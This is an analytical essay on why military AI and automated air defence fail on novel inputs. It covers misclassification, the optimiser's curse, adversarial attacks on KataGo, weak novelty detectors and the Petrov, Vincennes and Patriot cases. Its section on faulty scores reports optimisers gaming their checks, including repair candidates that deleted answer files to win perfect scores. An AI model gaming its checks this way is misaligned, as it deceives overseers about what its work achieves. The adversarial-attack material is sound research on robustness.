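A classifier shown an unfamiliar kind of object often favours one of the categories it knows instead of dividing its confidence evenly between them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. The classifier has learned only the features that separate the two animals. If the aeroplane happens to have one of the features that count towards "cat", the classifier may label it a cat with high confidence. The wings and engines make no difference, because the classifier never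 had to learn about them.

In 2003, the Patriot system's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The obvious fix is to add "unknown" to the list of classes. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes what this would require of a system that identifies drones by their radio signals. The system has to name the known drones correctly and put every other signal in an extra class. But its training data contain only known drones, so it has to learn to tell known signals from unknown ones without any examples of the unknown ones.

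### Data of another kind

A system can also fail when the right label is on its list but the evidence for that label has changed. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different, because it has learned the patterns of colour and shape that went with flooding in Houston. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An old target list can fail in the same way if it describes a building as it was years ago.

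A classifier's warnings can become less reliable when the mix of objects changes, even if it is as accurate on each kind of object as before. Suppose a classifier recognises every missile but mislabels one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile. In a test with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft, it gives 1,001 missile warnings, of which one is false. In a war with 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly flights, it gives 20 warnings, of which 10 are false.

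Ordinary testing can easily miss these problems. The US military grades the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9, and a prototype that works in an operational environment reaches level 7. Browne and Bailey point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that a model can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For instance, a successful demonstration in the desert is weak evidence that the model will work in the jungle.

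### Confidence outside the design envelope

The software's confidence can rise when it operates outside the conditions it was designed for. If confidence always fell there, an operator could ignore any answer below, say, 90 per cent, and these problems would matter less.

A program that tells helicopters from missiles by speed alone might learn in training to divide them at 300 metres per second. Its score for "missile" might rise by 1 for every 50 metres per second above that line, with the score for "helicopter" fixed at 0. At 500 metres per second the "missile" score is 4, which the formula above converts to a probability of 98.2 per cent. At 800 metres per second the probability is 99.995 per cent. For a meteor at 15,000 metres per second, it is so high that any console would round it to 100 per cent. The percentage depends only on how far the object lies on the missile side of the line,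 so it can be high even when the object is unlike any missile in the training data.

Real classifiers use many more features, but they have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. The problem was worse for a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96 per cent accurate on the kind of material it was trained on, but over 90 per cent of examples from two other collections passed as familiar.

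An assignment program may give only a plan and an expected loss, without reporting its confidence. The expected loss of 2.1 in the example looks the same whether A is a missile, a decoy or a friend.

### The optimiser's curse

An optimiser adds another problem because it selects plans by estimated scores, which contain errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the selected plan will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. A plan can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

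Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then $\tilde v_c \ge \tilde v_b$, because $c$ has the highest estimate, and $v_c \le v_b$, because $b$ is truly best. Therefore

$$\tilde v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b$$

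The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for $b$. It averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and $b$ is the best option regardless of the estimates. The left-hand side, the disappointment with the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

Smith and Winkler consider options that all have the same true value, with independent, normally distributed errors in the estimates. The highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. This disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported (Smith and Winkler, 2007, correction).

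These figures don't apply directly to weapon assignment. Two plans that differ by one interceptor share most of their errors, and shared errors reduce the disappointment. The curse also doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast of what the choice will achieve. In Smith and Winkler's example with unequal options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best one 73 per cent of the time.

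A program can pick the worse plan when some of its estimates are much less accurate than others. Suppose a familiar plan is truly worth 10, and its estimate is always 1 too high or 1 too low. An unfamiliar plan is worth 8, and its estimate is 5 too high or 5 too low. Half the time, the program estimates the unfamiliar plan at 13 and picks it, forecasting a better result than either plan could deliver. This matters for new threats because a program's estimates are likely to be least accurate for situations its designers had no data on.

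Smith and Winkler pull each estimate towards what such plans are usually worth, and pull less reliable estimates more strongly. If such plans are usually worth about 9, give or take 2, the unfamiliar plan's estimate falls from 13 to about 9.6. An estimate of 11 for the familiar plan falls only to 10.6, so the familiar plan now ranks higher. The correction still leads to the wrong choice when the familiar plan's estimate is 9, but it cuts the wrong choices from half to a quarter.

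Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to know what plans are usually worth and how large the errors are. For a new kind of attack, there may be no record to consult. Other corrections exist, such as choosing the winner with one part of the data and valuing it with another, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that their relative performance depends on how much the options differ. Splitting the data this way does best when the options are similar, while methods that draw repeated samples from the data often do well when the differences are moderate. But how much the options differ is part of what the user is trying to find out.

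### Plans that exploit a faulty score

The optimiser's curse arises even when errors are random and average out to zero. An evolutionary algorithm can also exploit systematic errors in its scoring program by breeding from the candidates that benefit from them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many first-hand examples from researchers.

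In 1997, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls how hard two drums resist as the cable runs out. Designs scored higher when they put less mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but designs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied an enormous force that would have been disastrous on a real ship. The number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force and therefore no stress.

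The other case involves GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to faulty software. Researchers scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with the correct answers, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files. The scoring program gave full marks when it found no files, so all the others got full marks too.

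Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 that researchers submitted, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The stories do show that it is hard to prevent, because experts leave out of a score many requirements they would never think of violating. An officer would not think to tell a planning program that a brigade can't drive through a lake, but if the simulator allows it, the program may well find a plan that depends on doing so.

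Feldt caught the error because the results were suspiciously good and there was time to investigate. An officer under attack will rarely have that time, and may welcome an unusually high score instead of questioning it.

### An opponent who looks for the gap

In the cases so far, the threat was new by accident. But an enemy has a reason to search for situations the designers missed. The clearest evidence of how well such a search can work comes from the board game Go.

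*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play many games against a fixed copy. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and with about 4,000 search steps per move it is much stronger than the best human players. At that setting, the attacking program beat it in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

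Amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones that KataGo misjudges, and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from records of the games and used it unaided to win more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

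KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, almost entirely by playing against itself. Nearly all its experience was therefore against opponents that played as it did.

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, whereas an enemy would rarely have a working copy of an air defence system. Still, the attack won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had played before. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. In other respects, defending is much easier in Go than in war. Both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and an attacker can only place a stone or pass. A real enemy can bring a weapon that was not in the simulator, and may need to succeed only once.

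### Robust optimisation

One way engineers allow for wrong inputs is robust optimisation, which scores each plan under a range of conditions rather than just one. It often picks the plan whose worst result is least bad.

In the three-interceptor example, suppose that A may be a real missile or a decoy.

| Plan | Loss if A is real | Loss if A is a decoy | Loss if A is a friend worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
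| Two on A, one on B | 2.1 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| One on A, two on B | 3.24 | 0.24 | 7.24 |
| All three on A | 6.27 | 6.0 | 15.73 |
| All three on B | 10.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If A could be either real or a decoy, the plan with the smallest worst-case loss is still the original one, with two interceptors on A. A common alternative is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a plan's loss and the lowest possible loss in the same conditions. The plan that does this moves one interceptor from A to B, but its largest regret is only slightly lower, at 1.14 compared with 1.15 for the original plan.

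The result is stranger if A is either a real missile or a friend. The plan with the least bad worst case then fires one interceptor at A, which has a 70 per cent chance of shooting A down if it is a friend and a 30 per cent chance of letting it through if it is a missile. This plan is robust in the technical sense, but no sensible officer would want it. They would want to find out what A is, and none of the plans includes that step.

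Ben-Haim describes another version, which starts from the result that the user needs. A plan's robustness is

$$\frac{\text{estimated value} - \text{required value}}{\text{size of a typical error}}$$

Suppose one plan has an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 4, and another has an estimate of 8 and a typical error of 1. A plan's robustness is the amount by which its estimate exceeds what the user needs, divided by its typical error. If the user needs at least 6, the first plan's robustness is 1 and the second's is 2, so the user should take the second. If the user needs at least 9, the first plan's robustness is 0.25 and the second's counts as zero because its estimate is too low, so the user should take the first. This method is useful because it shows how much estimated performance the user gives up for safety.

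Both methods work when the uncertainty is about a number or a possibility that somebody has listed. A robust plan offers no special protection against a threat outside the listed range.

### Wider simulation

Designers can lengthen the list by simulating more situations, with different weather, speeds, numbers and decoys. They can also automate the search for failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which trained agents make mistakes. Its evolutionary search keeps a varied collection of these situations instead of only the best one, and unlike the Go researchers' method, it doesn't require training a new opponent.

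Developers can use simulated evolution to test software because it tends to exploit errors. Feldt's failed carrier brakes contributed to this idea. A developer who finds a thousand ways to defeat a system before the enemy does can fix many of them.

However, the search takes place inside a simulator, which also has a design envelope. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who wanted to find stable arrangements of carbon atoms. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model did not rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated another physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. An enemy is harder to simulate than carbon, and Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

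### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more modest aim is for the software to detect cases it was not trained to handle and call a person. Most detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is, or how far the object lies from the training examples in terms of the features the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues argue that neither measurement shows whether the object is of a new kind.

Uncertainty does not reliably show that an object is new. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input, such as a picture that contains two known objects, and one trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. Measuring an object's distance from the training examples fails when the classifier never learned the features that set the new object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had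 not required it to separate cats from dogs, so its internal descriptions of them overlapped heavily, and a distance-based detector did barely better than chance.

Another experiment added an "unknown" class with its own examples. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of "unknown" were cups and skyscrapers. The network then classified bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups. It did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An air defence system trained on birds and balloons as examples of "unknown" might likewise classify a kite as unknown, but not a new drone built to look like a friendly helicopter.

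Even so, detectors have improved on standard tests. A common measure is the chance that a random unknown object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one; guessing would give 50 per cent. *SphOR* (2025) reports a rise from about 68 per cent for an early method to 94 per cent for a recent one on a simple set of images, and from about 58 to 83 per cent on a harder set.

A detector that scores high on this measure can still raise many false alarms. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study with six known classes of image and four unknown ones. With the detector set to catch 95 per cent of the unknown images, an older network wrongly rejected about 85 per cent of the known ones. CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions, wrongly rejected about 38 per cent. If the 38 per cent rate carried over to radar tracks, a crew that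 saw 200 ordinary aircraft a day would get about 75 false alarms and would probably soon start ignoring them.

Designers can reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more unknown objects. *HOpenCls* (2025), which deals with images that record many wavelengths of light, reports that some existing methods missed too many unknown classes and others flagged too much. Detection can therefore support an operator, but these methods perform too poorly for it to be the only safeguard.

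### Frequent retraining

If a system fails on something new, its developers can add the new case to the training data and retrain it. This works well once they have examples, but they have none when the first attack of its kind comes, and a capable enemy will respond to the fix.

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training, and new versions became almost immune to the original attacker but remained vulnerable to new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved program. According to *Beyond the Board*, the plain-language account by the research group FAR.AI, one attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65 per cent of games at about 4,000 search steps per move, and in 27 per cent at about 65,000. After the developer added examples of the new attacks, another attacker beat the May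 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at about 65,000 steps.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games at about 65,000 steps. To test whether the type of neural network was at fault, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different type. A new attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games at the same setting.

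These defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. A new attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defence, won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 steps, but only 4 per cent at about 4,000 steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

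Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, doubted that the particular variant any one attacker finds means very much. The similarity of the attacks is encouraging because it suggests that the program has a few deep weaknesses rather than many unrelated ones. But it also means that the program did not learn the general idea from many examples of the ring attack, though people can easily explain it to a novice.

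Robots show a similar pattern. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a driving system on a 60-metre road and a humanoid robot on a three-metre walk. Over eight rounds, new attacks defeated earlier defences, the defenders partly recovered, and some failures persisted. By the fifth round, attackers had begun to target a new defence itself. Each robot had only one eight-round run, so the exact order of wins and losses may be partly due to chance.

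### General-purpose models

A common claim is that artificial intelligence can't handle novelty. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, decision-support consultants writing for the policy institute CEPA, say that AI-powered vehicles often freeze when they meet something unexpected, or carry on without detecting anything unusual, whereas experienced people adapt.

This is too sweeping for current general-purpose models, which are trained on far more than any single-purpose classifier. In Bhatti and colleagues' study, CLIP, a model from 2021, more than halved the rate of false alarms, so newer models can probably do better. Li and colleagues also found that larger models with broader training distinguish more of the unfamiliar images, but the gains come slowly. Even in the largest model they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the features of some familiar and unfamiliar images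 overlapped, and no detector using those features could separate them.

Language models also aren't limited to a fixed list of categories, as assignment programs are. A user can describe an object that fits no category, and the model can suggest that it is a balloon or recommend a closer look before anyone fires. In this respect, general-purpose models are less brittle, especially when a situation is new to the designers but resembles something in the model's training data.

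They have also made it harder to find the situations in which these systems still fail. Probasco and colleagues point out that a tool with a narrow, well-defined purpose is easier to test, and that users are less likely to apply it to something nobody has tested. A program that calculates what a sniper can see from a given point has a clear limit, unlike a chatbot that identifies units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to a drone. The chatbot's conversational style also encourages users to treat it like a human companion. They will naturally try it on tasks that nobody has checked, and its fluent replies may give no sign that it is failing.

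General-purpose models offer less reassurance against a deliberate attack, because the attacker can use them too. The agents that attacked the robots and the agents that defended them were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, a commercially available model.

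## What do past failures of air defence and missile warning show?

Discussions of error in automated defence almost always include three cases. In 1983 Soviet warning software falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty did not believe it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their radar was tracking correctly. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the software reported missiles that did not exist. The cases support different conclusions, and popular accounts omit important details.

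### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and that its message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

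Petrov had some evidence against the alarm. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but operators could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. His instructions gave priority to the computer. He also knew the computer unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

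The rest of Petrov's reasoning was inference. He assumed that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, and five missiles were far too few. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks, which he doubted a real detection could do under those conditions. These were good reasons, but they fell well short of proof, since a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership might have looked much the same. Petrov told the BBC that he was never certain and thought the odds were 50-50. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, but was sure he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

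Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the geometry and found that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. Designers had chosen to have the satellites watch the fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But high cloud sits above much of the atmosphere, and near the equinox it could reflect a burst of infrared light that resembled a missile's exhaust. The angle chosen to prevent one kind of false alarm had therefore made another kind possible. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, though it fits the Soviet Union's subsequent decision to start watching the same fields from a second angle.

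Other sources support Petrov's account of the alarm itself, but what he noticed and how he reasoned come from interviews he gave after ten years of silence. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, says that there are virtually no documents on such incidents, and that most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. One semi-official history mentions the alarm, although it gives the month as July. A 1993 article in a Russian military journal reported that a high-level commission had blamed the software's handling of difficult lighting. Podvig, who has studied the Soviet nuclear forces for decades, sees no reason to doubt Petrov.

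According to Podvig, the launch alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, and Petrov's contribution was to tell headquarters that he judged it false. The popular account, as given by the BBC, is therefore wrong in saying that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors.

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between his centre and any decision to act (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022). The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on a warning alone. If the leadership had believed the alarm, the most it would have done was issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig concludes that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but concedes that nobody knows what would have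 happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed it, and the others recognised it as a mistake. Podvig thinks that the equipment's poor reliability helped, because operators who saw frequent malfunctions learned to suspect them. The incident suggests that Petrov underrated his colleagues. He believed that the Soviet Union was lucky to have him on duty, because they were career soldiers who had learned to obey orders.

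### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, its crew fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

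Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), drew on an unusually good record. The ship's tapes preserved what Aegis was tracking, second by second, and which buttons the operators pressed. They show an airliner inside its assigned corridor, sending a civilian identification code and climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, although the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them.

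The crew identified Flight 655 as an F-14 because of a single radio reply. Aircraft transponders reply in several modes, and about three minutes after take-off an operator picked up a military reply that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The equipment received replies from an area the operator selected, and that area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. It was probably still set to the airport after Flight 655 had left, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The reply never appeared again, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the airliner's civilian code. But by then "F-14" had spread over the ship's internal voice circuits. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

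The mistaken altitude reports are harder to explain. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, although his display showed it climbing. He kept repeating this until he was shouting. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one story may reject or misperceive data that contradict it. Three others in the room supported his report, though perhaps not independently. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without glancing at his own display, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

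Captain Will Rogers was meanwhile dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun and a turn at 30 knots that made the ship heel sharply. He had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. At about 10 miles he felt he could wait no longer. His large display could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on others to tell him.

The design of the Vincennes's combat system made both mistakes easier, although the sensor data were accurate and people often cite the case as pure human error. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended finding a way to show on the large display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Standing instructions for ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy" also contributed, and General George Crist, the regional commander, ordered them corrected.

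Reading the data correctly might not have saved the airliner. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the crew would still have faced an unidentified aircraft, assumed to be hostile, that was flying straight at them and not answering warnings. He doubted that the altitude report had been decisive, whereas Crist thought the last such report may have been pivotal. Both men had the same evidence, and it does not show which of them was right. Because the American military was investigating itself, there is reason for some suspicion of its finding of no culpable conduct on board and of Crowe's decision to assign the main responsibility to Iran. There is less reason to suspect the findings from the tapes, because they contradicted the ship's own report that the aircraft had been descending.

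In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American warship Stark in the Gulf. Revised rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

### The Tornado

The first of the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It had begun its descent when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. The crew sent an identification challenge and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

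The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could not check a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

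The inquiry thought the criteria should have been tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With hindsight this is clearly right. Tighter criteria protect friendly aircraft, but they also make the software less likely to recognise an unfamiliar weapon. A designer who wanted to catch a missile that nobody expected Iraq to own would choose broad criteria.

The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It estimated that they had about a minute, whereas Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. A crew might make a radio call in a minute but can check very little in ten seconds. In training, they had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms.

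### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Some units left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it, but switched their launchers to standby so they could not fire.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, so bringing a launcher to ready was equivalent to ordering it to fire. The first available launcher fired one of the newest Patriot interceptors, which carry their own seekers. The interceptor searched for the reported missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

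In Hawley's later account, the Patriot software was tracking a missile that did not exist, not the F/A-18, which happened to be where the interceptor went. Summaries usually say that Patriot mistook the jet for a ballistic missile, as does Hawley's own 2007 report. The crew believed the false track, but nobody decided to fire. The safeguard was a switch whose effect depended on the position of another switch, and the man giving the order either did not know this or forgot it.

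An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and the other two hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) was slightly more cautious, judging eight of the nine to be successes and the other a probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces, and the Board called the missile defence a substantial success.

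Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. It shot down coalition aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent, which the Army found unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. When real missiles are so few, even a rare mistake accounts for a large share of the alarms, as with the missile classifier in the previous section. Up to 60 Patriot units were watching those flights, which created millions of chances for a very unlikely error.

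The Board identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units lacked a shared picture of the sky, and the Board observed that a battery "can be very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft.

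### Trust, vigilance and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team concluded that constant alertness was largely the wrong thing to demand, because people are poor at watching for a rare event over long periods. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from anyone who monitors an automated system.

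The team traced the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 then made people less receptive to criticism. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war too, but the Army came out of it confident in automatic operation, and afterwards it used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

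The remaining training consisted mainly of drills. A crew that performed the steps correctly counted as ready for combat, even if it had never had to work out whether a track was real. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley places most of the blame on the organisation because the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

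Hawley has a stake in this conclusion, because he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the habit of trusting the system, and the Army's board criticised the drills, all without relying on his theory.

### What the Army changed

The quickest fix came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order more or less took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

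Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a better fix, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. It provides the control commanders had sought by keeping launchers on standby, without the problem the tactical director ran into. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the software's classifications.

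Changing the training as a whole was harder. Hawley's team demonstrated a programme in which operators practised difficult cases under expert instructors, with good results. Units bought some of the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new way of teaching. Routine reassignments kept moving people on before they became proficient. In a 2006 test of software meant to correct the problems of 2003, friendly shootdowns and the conditions that could lead to them were still common. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

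### Who was wrong

| Case | What the system indicated | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Five missiles that did not exist | Disbelieved it |
| Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner's true path, climbing | Believed it was a diving fighter |
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile, which was a friendly aircraft | Believed it and fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile that did not exist | Believed it and triggered a launch by accident |

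No general rule about trusting machines would have prevented all of these errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado should have trusted its computer less. The officers on the Vincennes might have spared the airliner if they had looked at their displays and believed them, but the same trust in the computer would have led Petrov to confirm an attack that was not happening.

Petrov and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado differed mostly in their circumstances. Petrov had a second source of evidence in the satellite picture, had no weapon to fire and was not himself about to be hit. The Patriot crew had a failed identification check and a poor link to everyone else. They believed that a missile was coming for them, and could expect to die if they waited and the missile was real. Petrov's system also had a reputation for malfunctions, while theirs had a reputation for shooting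 down Scuds. Neither reputation showed whether a given alert was true, but a bad one gave the operator a reason to check. It would be a mistake to attribute the difference to Petrov's character and then look for more people like him.

The crew of the Vincennes had more information than was available in either of the other cases, and they still misidentified the aircraft. Extra data helps only if someone under pressure looks at it, which is a good argument for Crowe's proposal to display altitude where the captain could see it.

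### Friendly fire by human shooters

Air defence crews and fighter pilots also destroy the wrong aircraft when no automatic launcher is involved. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Accounts differ, but reports point to a human shooter rather than a machine that fired by itself.

The Defense Science Board lists three cases of friendly fire involving Patriot in the 2003 war. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two of them. In the third, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

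Software may still share the blame in these cases, because a pilot who decides to fire may be relying on a wrong label from a radar or a failed identification check. But the cases show that removing the automatic mode would not end friendly fire, and that a fair comparison has to include how often people make the same error when they choose the target themselves.

### What three famous cases can prove

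Famous cases can refute a claim that something never happens. The Tornado case shows that requiring a person to approve a launch does not guarantee that anyone will catch the software's mistake. The Vincennes case shows that a crew can misunderstand a situation even when its sensors are accurate.

Past failures cannot show how often crews act on a false warning or how often they correctly dismiss one. Inquiries follow deaths, so a crew that waits thirty seconds and sees a hostile symbol change to friendly will probably not prompt one. Podvig notes that false alarms were common in the Soviet system, but outsiders know only a few in detail. The number of Patriot engagements in 2003 is known, but there is no public count of the false tracks that crews correctly ignored.

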